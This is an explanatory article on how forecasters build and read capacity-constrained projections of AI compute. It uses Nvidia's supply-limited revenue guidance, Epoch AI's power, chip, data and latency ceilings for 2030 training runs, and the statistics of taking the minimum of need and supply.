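# How forecasters should use capacity-constrained projections of AI compute and capability

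## What is a capacity-constrained projection?

A capacity-constrained projection is a forecast of AI compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, that accounts for limits on supply. It starts with a simpler forecast, made by extending a past growth rate or adding up what buyers want, and lowers it wherever it exceeds what chip factories, memory makers, builders and power companies can deliver by the date in question. Companies, governments and researchers forecast compute because the amount affects how capable AI systems become and how much electricity and money they use.

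Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, issued such a projection in August 2026. On its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, gave official guidance of about 70% revenue growth in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, and called this a "supply-constrained outlook". Kress added that customers' own forecasts pointed to "our growth doubling next year", which could mean twice the revenue or twice the growth rate. Three analysts on the call took it to mean that demand would grow by 100%, and the chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered all three without correcting the number. Huang said that demand was "much greater than 70%". Growth of 100% is the most natural reading of Kress's remark, but it is not official guidance.

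If Nvidia's revenue in the current year is set at 100, customers want 200 next year and Nvidia can supply 170, leaving 30 unmet. Buyers therefore get 85% of what they want, a milder shortage than the growth rates of 70% and 100% suggest. Fortune (2026) calculated that 70% growth would bring revenue to between $690 billion and $700 billion, which implies a base a little above $400 billion and unmet demand of roughly $120 billion.

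In November Nvidia raised the supply figure, its forecast of fiscal 2028 revenue growth, to 75%. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* attributed the increase to stronger demand and to extra manufacturing capacity that Nvidia expected to secure. Kress, Nvidia's CFO, repeated the 75% forecast on December 1 and said that demand still exceeded supply, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026). The new percentage also applies to a higher base, because revenue in the current year had beaten expectations.

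### Units and the supply chain

Nvidia's guidance is in dollars, which are a poor measure of compute. Forecasters mostly use three other units. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. H100-equivalents measure a mixed stock of AI chips by the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) that would have the same peak speed. A gigawatt, or a billion watts, measures the electrical power a data center can draw.

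A chip's speed and power use link these units. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calculates that 1,000 H100s running for two months at 30% of peak speed perform around 10²⁴ FLOP. It also estimates that a site with over a million graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia sells, needs more than 1 gigawatt. Power per chip varies across generations. Nvidia expects about 1.5 million of its newer GPUs to fill a 4.25-gigawatt campus, which is about 2.8 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling and other equipment. A chip count is therefore of little use unless the forecaster converts it to a common standard.

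Converting from revenue is riskier still. Nvidia puts its revenue opportunity at about $25 billion per gigawatt for its Blackwell systems and $40 billion for their successor, Vera Rubin. If every sale switched from Blackwell to Vera Rubin within a year, revenue growth of 70% would equip only 6% more gigawatts (1.7 × 25 ÷ 40 ≈ 1.06). The number of operations could rise by far more than 70%, since Nvidia advertises 30 times the throughput per megawatt for Vera Rubin over the last version of Blackwell. The real switch will be much less complete (Vera Rubin brought in just under a fifth of data center revenue in its first quarter of production shipments), but revenue growth would still overstate growth in gigawatts and could understate growth in operations. Price increases also distort the figure. *AI infrastructure supply and demand* (2026), a compilation of disclosures from 42 companies, reports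 that Nvidia told customers to expect increases of more than 15% from the start of 2027. If all of next year's sales carried a 15% increase, revenue growth of 70% would amount to growth of 48% at constant prices.

AI compute depends on a long chain of suppliers. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC prints processors onto silicon wafers with machines from the Dutch company ASML. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less capacity for other products. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging, using a process it calls CoWoS. Server makers build the packaged chips into racks. The racks need a building with cooling, network links, and electricity from the grid or its own power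 plant.

The scarcest input limits how many chips the industry can make, so extra capacity elsewhere doesn't raise output. If there is enough memory for 8 million chips and enough packaging for 10 million, the industry can make only 8 million, and forecasters call memory the binding limit. In August 2026 the compilation of company disclosures identified memory as the current binding limit and electricity as the likely one from 2027. When an analyst asked Huang to rank the constraints behind the 70%, he replied that the entire supply chain was "challenged". Nvidia's 170 is therefore a total without a breakdown, although Kress singled out memory as the component whose price had risen more than the company expected.

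### Five kinds of number

News reports often put figures for future compute side by side that describe different things. A forecaster has to know whether a number describes what buyers want, what someone has announced, what one input would allow, what remains possible after applying the limits, or what will probably happen.

Unconstrained need is the compute that buyers would use at a stated price if supply were unlimited. The most extreme estimate in circulation comes from GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI released in March 2025. In GATE, investment funds chips and research, more compute lets AI automate more tasks, automation raises output, and part of that output is reinvested in AI. A hypothetical "social planner" chooses how much to invest to maximize the lifetime welfare of a typical household. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the optimal investment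 for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The figure is so large because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and if AI could eventually do most of their work, reaching that point even slightly sooner would justify enormous investment. In a version where developers capture only part of the benefit of their research and investors doubt how far automation will go, the optimal share fell to about 15% of world output, which is still many times actual spending.

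The $25 trillion is what GATE's planner would invest, which is different from what buyers with budgets would demand. The model includes a cost for expanding too quickly, so its supply is not strictly unlimited. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), gave a lower figure of nearly $20 trillion a year and listed it among the model's unrealistic predictions. Potlogea and Ho offer several reasons why real investors hold back, including fear of regulation or special taxes and uncertainty about the cost of automating physical work. They concede that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. Kress expected the five largest cloud companies to make capital investments of nearly $800 billion in 2026, about a thirtieth of GATE's figure, and a shortage of chips explains little of the gap. When Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure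 in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. For most forecasting purposes, the 200 in Nvidia's case is the better estimate of need because it is based on what actual customers expect to buy within a year.

An announced plan is what a company intends to build, which can be more or less than the supply chain allows. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments amount to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment through 2030. How much of such a plan becomes operating capacity depends on money as well as chips. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, had 4.2 gigawatts under contract in August 2026 and 1.5 gigawatts in operation. Specialized cloud companies like CoreWeave together had $45 billion to $50 billion in available funds, against $165 billion to $175 billion of contracted construction.

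A capacity ceiling is the most compute that one input would allow by a given date. For example, the power supply at the 4.25-gigawatt Ohio campus that OpenAI will use sets a ceiling of about 1.5 million GPUs for each generation of equipment installed there. This ceiling doesn't depend on whether enough memory is available for that many GPUs, or whether OpenAI still wants them when the buildings are ready.

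A capacity-constrained projection takes the lowest of need and the ceilings. Nvidia's ceiling of 170 is also the projection only because need is higher. If customers wanted 150, the projection would drop to 150 and the ceiling would stay at 170. Some projections of this type limit the speed of growth instead of the quantity. Epoch AI started from OpenAI's stock of compute, then worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year, and found that the trend led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. It then assumed that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time, the wait between a decision to build and the first use. A company can buy GPUs in about half a year, but a new data center takes one to two years and a new chip factory four to five. With the longer lead times, the trillion-dollar cluster arrives around 2035.

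The five-year delay depends on the assumption about lead times. Epoch AI itself points out that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its Colossus data center in 122 days, when a project of that size typically takes about two years. The estimate also concerns a company's total compute, so a developer could keep enlarging its training runs for another year or two by giving them a larger share of its existing machines.

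The expected outcome is the average of everything that might happen, with each possibility weighted by its probability. For Nvidia, the nearest public stand-in is financial analysts' average forecast just before the August call, which Reuters' *Nvidia forecasts 70% sales growth in 2027* reported as 44% growth, or 144 on the scale used above. The stand-in is rough because an average of analysts' best guesses is not a probability-weighted average, and the analysts did not yet know what Nvidia knew about its own supply. Nvidia's own forecast, by contrast, was what it could ship if customers kept wanting more than it could make. An expected outcome must also include the chance that credit becomes scarce or a supplier falls behind, and it can be lower than both need and capacity. It must include the chance of better results too. Nvidia forecast $108 billion for the quarter that ended in October,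 for example, and took in $115.8 billion.

### When a plan shrinks

OpenAI's compute plans appeared to fall by more than half in early 2026, but there is little evidence that the chip shortage was the cause. Altman had spoken of a commitment to spend $1.4 trillion on developing 30 gigawatts. In February the company was aiming for roughly $600 billion of compute spending through 2030, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026). Press coverage presented the smaller number as a response to doubts about whether OpenAI's revenue could support the larger one. The company had taken in $13 billion in 2025, while the cost of running its models had quadrupled and its adjusted gross margin had fallen from 40% to 33%.

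The plan may have shrunk by less than the $800 billion difference between the two figures, because they measure different things. The $1.4 trillion was the cost of developing a certain amount of computing power, and Altman's statement, as reported, gave no end date. The $600 billion covers spending only through 2030. OpenAI will occupy the Ohio campus under 20-year leases, for example, so a total of all commitments would include the full rent, while a total through 2030 would exclude most of it.

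By summer, OpenAI's projection was rising again. Mint's *OpenAI's Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* reported that the company raised it to about $750 billion through 2030 after signing new agreements with cloud providers. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reported that a July presentation to investors put the compute bill at $856 billion, 43% above the February figure. Memory grew scarcer throughout this period. Contract prices for ordinary memory chips nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and rose by around another 60% in the second. OpenAI's plan thus fell and then rose during one continuous shortage, which makes it a poor gauge of supply. Sources also describe the $750 billion differently, with Mint calling it projected spending and the compilation of company disclosures listing it as compute that OpenAI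 "has committed" to.

Even a real cut by one large buyer may leave Nvidia's total sales unchanged. Suppose a company like OpenAI cancels some of its orders, and demand for Nvidia's products next year falls from 200 to 190. If Nvidia can make only 170, it still sells all 170 because other customers take the chips, and unmet demand shrinks from 30 to 20. Output falls only if demand drops below 170 or the cut worries suppliers enough that they build less.

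## How is a projection fitted to limits on power and chips?

To find out whether a shortage of chips or electricity will hold back training, a forecaster converts both into FLOP. The conversion from chips takes one line:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds of training

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice. They spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or other chips. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, puts typical utilization at 30% to 40%.

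Suppose a developer runs 1 million H100-equivalents for 100 days at 40% utilization. Each has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run comes to 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶, or about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is roughly 170 times the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and seven times that of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

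At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, those million chips draw 1.4 gigawatts. An H100 uses 0.7 kilowatts by itself, and the rest of the server uses about as much again. Cooling and power distribution add roughly another fifth, so Epoch AI uses 1.7 kilowatts per H100 for a whole facility. At that rate, the utility has to supply 1.7 gigawatts for the million chips. A site with a total supply of 1 gigawatt has room for about 590,000 H100s, which dividing by the server figure would overstate as 710,000. Newer chips do more operations per watt, so the power needed per H100-equivalent falls over time.

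### Four limits on a training run in 2030

Several later estimates draw on *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which Epoch AI published in August 2024. The training compute of the largest models had reached roughly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and was growing about fourfold a year. Six more years at that pace would bring it to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Epoch asked whether power, chips, training data and the speed of communication between chips would allow a training run that large. Its ranges are 80% intervals, so it put a 10% chance on a result below the range and 10% on one above.

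**Power.** Epoch AI first estimated how much power a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need. It compared the run with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. The new run would use about 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce the power required. Chips would become four times as energy-efficient by 2030. Developers would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which stores numbers less precisely and doubles the operations per watt. They would also train for three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power required by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Meta's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

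"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" estimates the power supply by starting with about 40 gigawatts of US data center capacity and assuming growth of 15% a year, in line with forecasts from utilities and analysts, to reach 90 gigawatts in 2030. Non-AI data centers, growing at 8% a year, would use 60 gigawatts of that, leaving 30 for AI. The best-equipped company might hold a third of AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one training run, which would then use about 26% of AI capacity, or 8 gigawatts. Allowing for uncertainty at each step widens the estimate to between 2 and 45 gigawatts, enough for a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

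The 30 gigawatts for AI is the difference between two large numbers, so it is very sensitive to the growth rate of total capacity. At 10% growth a year, about 12 gigawatts would remain for AI, and at 20%, about 60. Epoch AI considered anything from 10% to 30% achievable.

No single campus was likely to supply 8 gigawatts. Epoch AI expected campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, which would support 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so the largest runs would have to span several sites. The sites would need to exchange updates to the model after every batch of training data. Epoch AI found that fiber links on the existing growth trend could support runs of at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and that more fiber would be cheap compared with the chips. Its analysis left out power plants that developers might build for themselves. It expected power to be affordable in 2030, at about 40% of the cost of the chips, but transmission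 lines typically take about ten years to build, and the wait to connect a new plant to the US grid had reached five years.

Chip supply looked less limited than power. The main constraints on production were advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. TSMC planned to raise packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026, and forecasts of growth in memory supply ranged from 45% to 60% a year. From these figures, Epoch AI assumed that the output of AI processors would grow by 30% to 100% a year, with new chips 44% faster each year. Silicon wafers were plentiful, since 2 million H100s would use only about 5% of TSMC's capacity on the relevant production process.

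After dividing the chips among developers and setting some aside to serve users, the researchers estimated that 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents would be available for the largest run, with a median of 100 million. An H100 reaches 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilization, 100 million of them would take about 130 days to complete the median run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A run that stayed on the fourfold trend would need only 16 million H100-equivalents for six months.

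**Data.** Language models train on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI used the "Chinchilla" rule of 20 training tokens for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. A dataset of D tokens therefore supports a model with D/20 parameters and a training run of 6 × D × D/20, or 0.3 × D², FLOP. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is below the trend.

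Images, video, new text and repeated passes over the same material brought the estimate to between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens. Because compute rises roughly with the square of the data, this 50-fold range in tokens becomes a range of more than 3,000-fold in FLOP. The estimate excludes synthetic data, which is text that AI models generate for training. Epoch AI thought synthetic data might remove the data limit altogether, but with roughly double the compute for a given model.

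Latency limits the size of a training run because a model has to finish one batch of data before it starts the next, and extra chips cannot shorten a batch below a certain minimum time. A model with 700 trillion parameters that learns from 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens in batches of 60 million would need about 230 million batches. With some 900 layers and at least 120 microseconds per layer, each batch would take a little over a tenth of a second, so the run would last more than nine months however many chips the developer bought. It would use 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. After adding delays between servers and allowing for larger batches, the researchers put the ceiling at 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP. Even the bottom of that range is 15 times what the fourfold trend requires.

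| Limit | Growth assumed | Available to the largest run in 2030 | Ceiling in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | US data center capacity, 10–30% a year | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | AI processors made, 30–100% a year | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | Web text, about 50% in total by 2030 | 400 trillion–20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
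| Latency | Batch size rises with model size | Up to nine months of training | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

### Combining the limits

The lowest of the four ceilings sets the size of the run. Epoch AI expected power to be the lowest, followed by chips. It concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, the same size that the fourfold trend gives, so the limits did not reduce the projection. On the central estimates, the run would need 6 gigawatts of power and the developer could get 8.

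Central estimates alone can mislead, because any one of several uncertain inputs may turn out low. If power and chips each had an even chance of being sufficient, the chance of having enough of both would be a quarter if the two were unrelated and a half if they always rose and fell together. Epoch AI drew random values for each input and correlated some of them. For example, it set a correlation of 0.5 between growth in power and growth in chip production, because heavy investment in AI would raise both.

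One of these correlations seems to have the wrong sign. The published list has a correlation of +0.5 between the length of training runs and growth in power capacity, on the grounds that developers would train for longer if power were scarce. That reasoning implies a negative correlation. With a positive one, scarce power tends to coincide with short runs, which makes the range of ceilings wider than the reasoning supports.

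The conclusion is also less certain than it sounds. On a logarithmic scale, 2 × 10²⁹ is the midpoint of the power range. That suggests roughly even odds that power would allow a run of this size, and the need for chips and data can only lower those odds. Yet the study's introduction calls such a run "very likely possible". Both can be true only if power supply can grow faster than the model's forecasts. The researchers called their power assumptions conservative, but the model doesn't include an estimate of how much more power could be available.

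### How far the assumptions move the ceiling

Even with a known stock of chips, the ceiling depends on how a developer uses them. Epoch AI estimated that customers had received roughly 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025. The table applies the conversion formula to that stock at the H100's 16-bit speed and varies one assumption at a time, except in the last two rows.

| Share of chips in one run | Utilization | Length of run | FLOP |
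|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 40% | 100 days | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |
| 26% | 30% | 100 days | 1.0 × 10²⁸ |
| 26% | 40% | 60 days | 0.8 × 10²⁸ |
| 26% | 40% | 270 days | 3.6 × 10²⁸ |
| 16% | 40% | 100 days | 0.8 × 10²⁸ |
| 40% | 40% | 100 days | 2.1 × 10²⁸ |
| 16% | 30% | 60 days | 0.4 × 10²⁸ |
| 40% | 40% | 270 days | 5.6 × 10²⁸ |

With the same number of chips, the highest result is 15 times the lowest. Utilization affects the result least. In 2024, Epoch AI used ranges of 16% to 40% for the share and two to nine months for the run length. Later evidence suggests that both values are at or below the low end of these ranges.

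The share assumes that developers put 80% of their compute into training. Epoch AI reasoned that a developer would use equal amounts of compute for training and for serving users in 2029, then need four times as much for training in 2030 while serving the 2029 models with the same amount. Training would then take four-fifths of the 2030 total. But *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, found that inference (running finished models) had received 60% to 80% of compute in the available disclosures. It also estimated that the largest training runs were using about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity, about a tenth of the 26% in the earlier study. A 100-day run on 2.5% of the 15-million-chip stock would reach only 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

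Because that share is low, training runs can grow faster than the world's chip stock for some years by taking more of it. The low share also means that the ceiling for 2030 assumes much more concentration than developers had shown.

Run length affects power even more directly. The 2024 calculation assumed a run of about 216 days, triple Llama's 72. *AI in 2030* cites recent reports that training runs for leading models had settled at around two months. If runs in 2030 last 60 days, the power needed for the same 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would rise from 6 gigawatts to about 20, well above the central estimate of supply.

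### The 4-to-16-gigawatt estimate

The white paper by EPRI and Epoch AI estimates how much power the largest training run will need by 2030. It calculates growth in power by dividing growth in training compute by growth in run length and growth in energy efficiency. With compute growing fourfold a year, runs lengthening by 26% and hardware becoming 40% more efficient, power grows by 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3-fold a year. The forecast keeps compute growth at around 4.2-fold a year, slows the lengthening of runs to 10% to 20%, and assumes efficiency gains of 33% to 52%. Power then grows between 2.2-fold and 2.9-fold a year. From about 100 megawatts in early 2025, the power needed for the largest run rises to 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030.

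The range of 4 to 16 gigawatts is the power the largest training run would need if training compute kept growing at its past rate. It is not a narrower version of the 2024 study's range of 2 to 45 gigawatts, which is an estimate of supply. EPRI warns that the 4 to 16 gigawatt forecast does not account for limits on delivering power, and adds that 10-gigawatt runs may not be feasible by 2030 even across several sites.

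If only 8 gigawatts of power are available, a projected need of 4 gigawatts stays the same, while a projected need of 16 is cut to 8. Halving the power halves the FLOP if nothing else changes. Compute that grows 4.2-fold a year doubles in about six months, so even this cut would delay the projection by only about six months, provided that growth then continued at the same rate.

The need for power is also uncertain, because a developer that cannot lengthen its runs might settle for a smaller model instead of building a bigger cluster, as the forecast assumes it will. EPRI acknowledges this and also shows a simple extrapolation of past growth in power, which runs along the bottom of the range. A separate extrapolation by Epoch AI, based on the power requirements of AI supercomputers, gives 9 gigawatts in 2030.

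The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on advanced AI, repeats the estimate that the largest runs will need 4 to 16 gigawatts. It says limits on chip production are "unlikely to prevent further scaling" at current rates until 2030 if investment lasts. It considers a run with 100,000 times the training compute of GPT-4 (about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP) possible by then, while the trend requires 10,000 times (about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP). The larger number is within Epoch AI's range for chips but is ten times its combined estimate, so it is best read as a ceiling for chips alone.

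These three publications offer less independent support than they seem to. Epoch AI produced the first and co-wrote the second. The safety report uses the same power range and the same assumption that one company holds 10% to 40% of the world's AI chips. If Epoch AI's inputs are wrong, all three are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

### What has changed since 2024

Most of the supply estimates have gone up. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centers will use 9% to 17% of US electricity in 2030. EPRI puts this about 60% above its 2024 projections, citing record levels of development over the previous 18 months. The highest 2024 scenario implied around 70 gigawatts of data center capacity. Adding 60% gives 112 gigawatts, and subtracting the same 60 gigawatts for other uses leaves about 52 for AI, compared with 30 in Epoch AI's study. The 2025 white paper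 had already arrived at more than 50 by extrapolating chip sales and investment. With a 26% share of AI capacity, the largest run could draw about 13 gigawatts instead of 8.

Individual sites are growing quickly too. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, had about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in operation in November. That reaches the bottom of the 1-to-5-gigawatt range for 2030 four years early. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At this pace, it would reach 5 gigawatts in late 2028 and about 30 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for all AI data centers in the United States combined was no larger than that, so forecasters need to check a trend like this against supply.

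Epoch AI also projects that Meta's Hyperion campus will hold 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. Running all of them for 100 days at 40% utilization would yield about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is already within the range projected in 2024 for a single campus in 2030.

Chip production is growing within the assumed range. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The 2024 assumptions (30% to 100% more processors a year, each 44% faster) imply growth of 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. By August 2026, memory had become the scarcest input, which the 2024 study did not predict.

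The largest developers also plan to have more compute sooner than the 2024 study projected. The study implied that the leading company would hold about 10 gigawatts in 2030. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and, according to Epoch AI, internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. This is a plan, and it covers all of OpenAI's uses of compute, so it provides little evidence of the size of a single training run.

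The evidence on shorter training runs, however, points to a lower estimate. Thirteen gigawatts would power about 7.6 million H100s, or 30 million H100-equivalents if chips become four times as efficient. At 8-bit speed and 40% utilization, these chips would complete about 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 60 days. The extra power therefore roughly makes up for the shorter run, leaving the total somewhat below the original 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The total would be lower still if developers keep using most of their chips for inference.

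In 2025, Epoch AI restated its own projection at close to this figure, with the largest run of 2030 using about 10²⁹ FLOP and 10 gigawatts if trends continue. Epoch was more cautious about power than in the 2024 study, and allowed that runs beyond the low gigawatts might be logistically impossible by 2030. It still thought the most likely outcome was that the trends would mostly continue.

### Feasible and likely are different claims

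Epoch AI called a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP feasible by 2030, meaning that a determined developer could obtain the inputs. It did not assess whether anyone would pay for them. It estimated that the hardware would cost around $200 billion for a three-month run, or about half that if the run lasted twice as long. The forecast therefore holds only if a developer is willing to spend on that scale and to use so much of its hardware for one model.

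Either condition could fail while chips and power remain plentiful. Investors might pull back during a recession or after disappointing gains from larger models. A developer might get better returns from several medium-sized runs, or from serving more customers. EPRI notes that Amazon's campus for Anthropic could be used to train smaller models or run finished ones if a single enormous run proves unnecessary. A site large enough for such a run is therefore weak evidence that the run will take place.

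Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60% chance that the inputs for the run will be available by 2030 and, if they are, a 50% chance that some developer uses them this way. Multiplying these gives a 30% probability of the run, even though it is more likely than not to be feasible. The second probability is much harder to estimate than the first because it depends on what developers expect a larger model to earn, which a forecaster can't work out from the number of chips or gigawatts available.

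## Why can the expected outcome lie below both need and capacity?

Suppose the need for compute and the supply of it are independent, and each is equally likely to be 80 or 120. Both average 100, so a projection built from averages gives 100. But the smaller of the two limits how much compute is in use, so use reaches 120 only when both are 120, which happens one time in four. Otherwise it is 80. The expected outcome is (80 + 80 + 80 + 120) ÷ 4, or 90.

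The general rule is

Y = min(D, S₁, S₂, ...)

where D is need, each S is one capacity ceiling, and Y is the outcome, all in the same unit and for the same date. Since Y never exceeds any of these quantities, its average can't exceed the average of any of them. It is lower than the smallest average if there is any chance that one of the other quantities comes in below the one with that average.

With a single ceiling, the expected outcome equals average supply minus average unused supply. In the example, there is a one-in-four chance that supply is 120 and need is 80, which leaves 40 unused. Unused supply therefore averages 10, and the expected outcome is 100 − 10 = 90.

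Savage (2000), in *The Flaw of Averages*, described the same mistake at an imaginary microchip company. A product manager expects demand of 50,000 to 150,000 chips, the boss asks for a single number, and the company builds a plant for 100,000. Demand below 100,000 reduces profit, but demand above that can't raise it, because the plant is already full. If every level of demand in the range were equally likely, the plant would sell 87,500 chips on average. The general principle is Jensen's inequality. As Savage (2026) explains in *The Flaw of Averages Trifecta*, when a result depends nonlinearly on uncertain inputs, its average generally differs from the result for average inputs. Economists apply the minimum rule to markets in which prices fail to balance supply and demand. In a survey of that work, *Theoretical and Econometric Modeling of Disequilibrium*, Andreassen (1993) derives the same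 result, that expected transactions are lower than both expected demand and expected supply.

### The formula for two quantities

Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, published formulas for the larger of two quantities that follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve extended to two related quantities). Reversing the signs gives the smaller. Nadarajah and Kotz (2008), in *Exact Distribution of the Max/Min of Two Gaussian Random Variables*, write out both versions. For need and one supply limit, the expected outcome is

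E[Y] = a × Φ(−k) + b × Φ(k) − w × φ(k)

- a is average need and b is average supply.
- w = √(s² + t² − 2rst), where s and t are the standard deviations of need and supply and r is the correlation between them. It is the standard deviation of the gap between need and supply.
- k = (a − b) ÷ w, the average gap measured in units of w.
- Φ(k) is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) is below k.
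- φ(k) is the height of the standard normal curve at k, which is 0.399 when k is 0.

If need and supply are independent and each averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20, then w is √800, or 28.3, and k is 0. The formula gives an expected outcome of 50 + 50 − 28.3 × 0.399, or 88.7. If average need is 120 instead, k is 0.71 and the expected outcome rises to 96.0.

| Average need | Average supply | Expected outcome | Effect of one more unit of average supply |
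|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 88.7 | 0.50 |
| 120 | 100 | 96.0 | 0.76 |
| 140 | 100 | 99.0 | 0.92 |
| 160 | 100 | 99.8 | 0.98 |

The loss is largest when need and supply are about equal, and it almost disappears in a deep shortage. When need averages 160, there are more buyers than chips even in a year of weak demand, so average supply is a good estimate of the outcome. The last column gives the probability that supply is the smaller quantity, so an extra unit of capacity raises the expected outcome by about half a unit in a balanced market and by nearly a full unit in a severe shortage.

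Adding more limits lowers the expected outcome further. With three independent quantities that each average 100 and have a standard deviation of 20, the expected outcome is 83.1, and with four it is 79.4. For more than two quantities, Clark's method treats the smaller of the first two as if it were normally distributed, combines it with the third, and so on. For the three quantities above, this gives 83.05, while the exact answer is 83.07. The order in which the quantities are combined can affect the result, but in *Propagating Elevation-Map Uncertainty Through the Contact Maximum in Closed Form* (2026), which uses the method on terrain maps, changing the order typically moved the average by less than 0.1%.

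This can mislead forecasters, because a longer list of limits produces a lower forecast. Someone who replaces "chip supply" with separate entries for memory, packaging and wafers, and treats them as independent, will lower the projection without any new information. *The Seven Thirteen Deadly Sins of Averaging*, a chapter by Savage, gives the extreme example of a software project with ten parallel tasks. If each task has an even chance of taking no more than six months, the whole project has less than one chance in a thousand of finishing by then. That figure is correct if the tasks are independent, but limits on AI compute share causes.

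### When need and supply move together

In the opening example, suppose that a boom raises both need and supply to 120 and a slump lowers both to 80. The outcome is 120 or 80 with even odds, so it averages 100. Now suppose that need and supply always move in opposite directions. One of them is always 80, so the outcome is always 80 too. Need and supply each average 100 in every version, but the expected outcome is 100, 90 or 80 depending on their correlation.

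Normal distributions follow the same pattern. With averages of 100 and standard deviations of 20, a correlation of 0.5 raises the expected outcome from 88.7 to 92.0, and a perfect correlation raises it to 100, but only because the two standard deviations are equal. If need has a standard deviation of 30 and supply one of 10, the expected outcome is still only 92.0 with a perfect correlation, because need falls below supply in a slump and rises above it in a boom.

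High demand raises supply mainly because buyers help pay for new capacity. In September 2026, Rooprai reported in *Micron's AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells* that customers of the memory maker Micron had raised their financial commitments under long-term agreements from $22 billion to $32 billion in about three months. Most of this was in cash deposits, and Micron had increased its planned spending on new capacity. Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung advances jump 70% amid shift to long-term memory deals* that Samsung's advance payments rose by 70.4% in the first half of the year.

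If investors stop funding AI companies, orders fall and so does the money for factories. The industry has discussed whether memory makers should help finance AI companies' purchases. Hsiao (2026), in *South Korean chipmakers face financing dilemma behind AI memory demand*, points out that this support would protect future orders but expose suppliers to their customers' investment risks. If suppliers provided it, a large customer's failure could reduce both need and a supplier's ability to expand.

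Timing can weaken or reverse this correlation. Next year's supply depends mostly on factories that companies have already started, so a sudden change in demand hardly affects it. Over five years, supply has time to respond. In between, capacity ordered during a boom may open during a slump. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) includes such a scenario, in which demand for memory bandwidth peaks in 2027 and prices crash in 2028 as new factories open. In the paper's good scenarios, capacity rises to follow demand, and in its bad ones, companies cancel investments, which implies a positive correlation over longer periods. Forecasters therefore shouldn't use the same correlation for every year.

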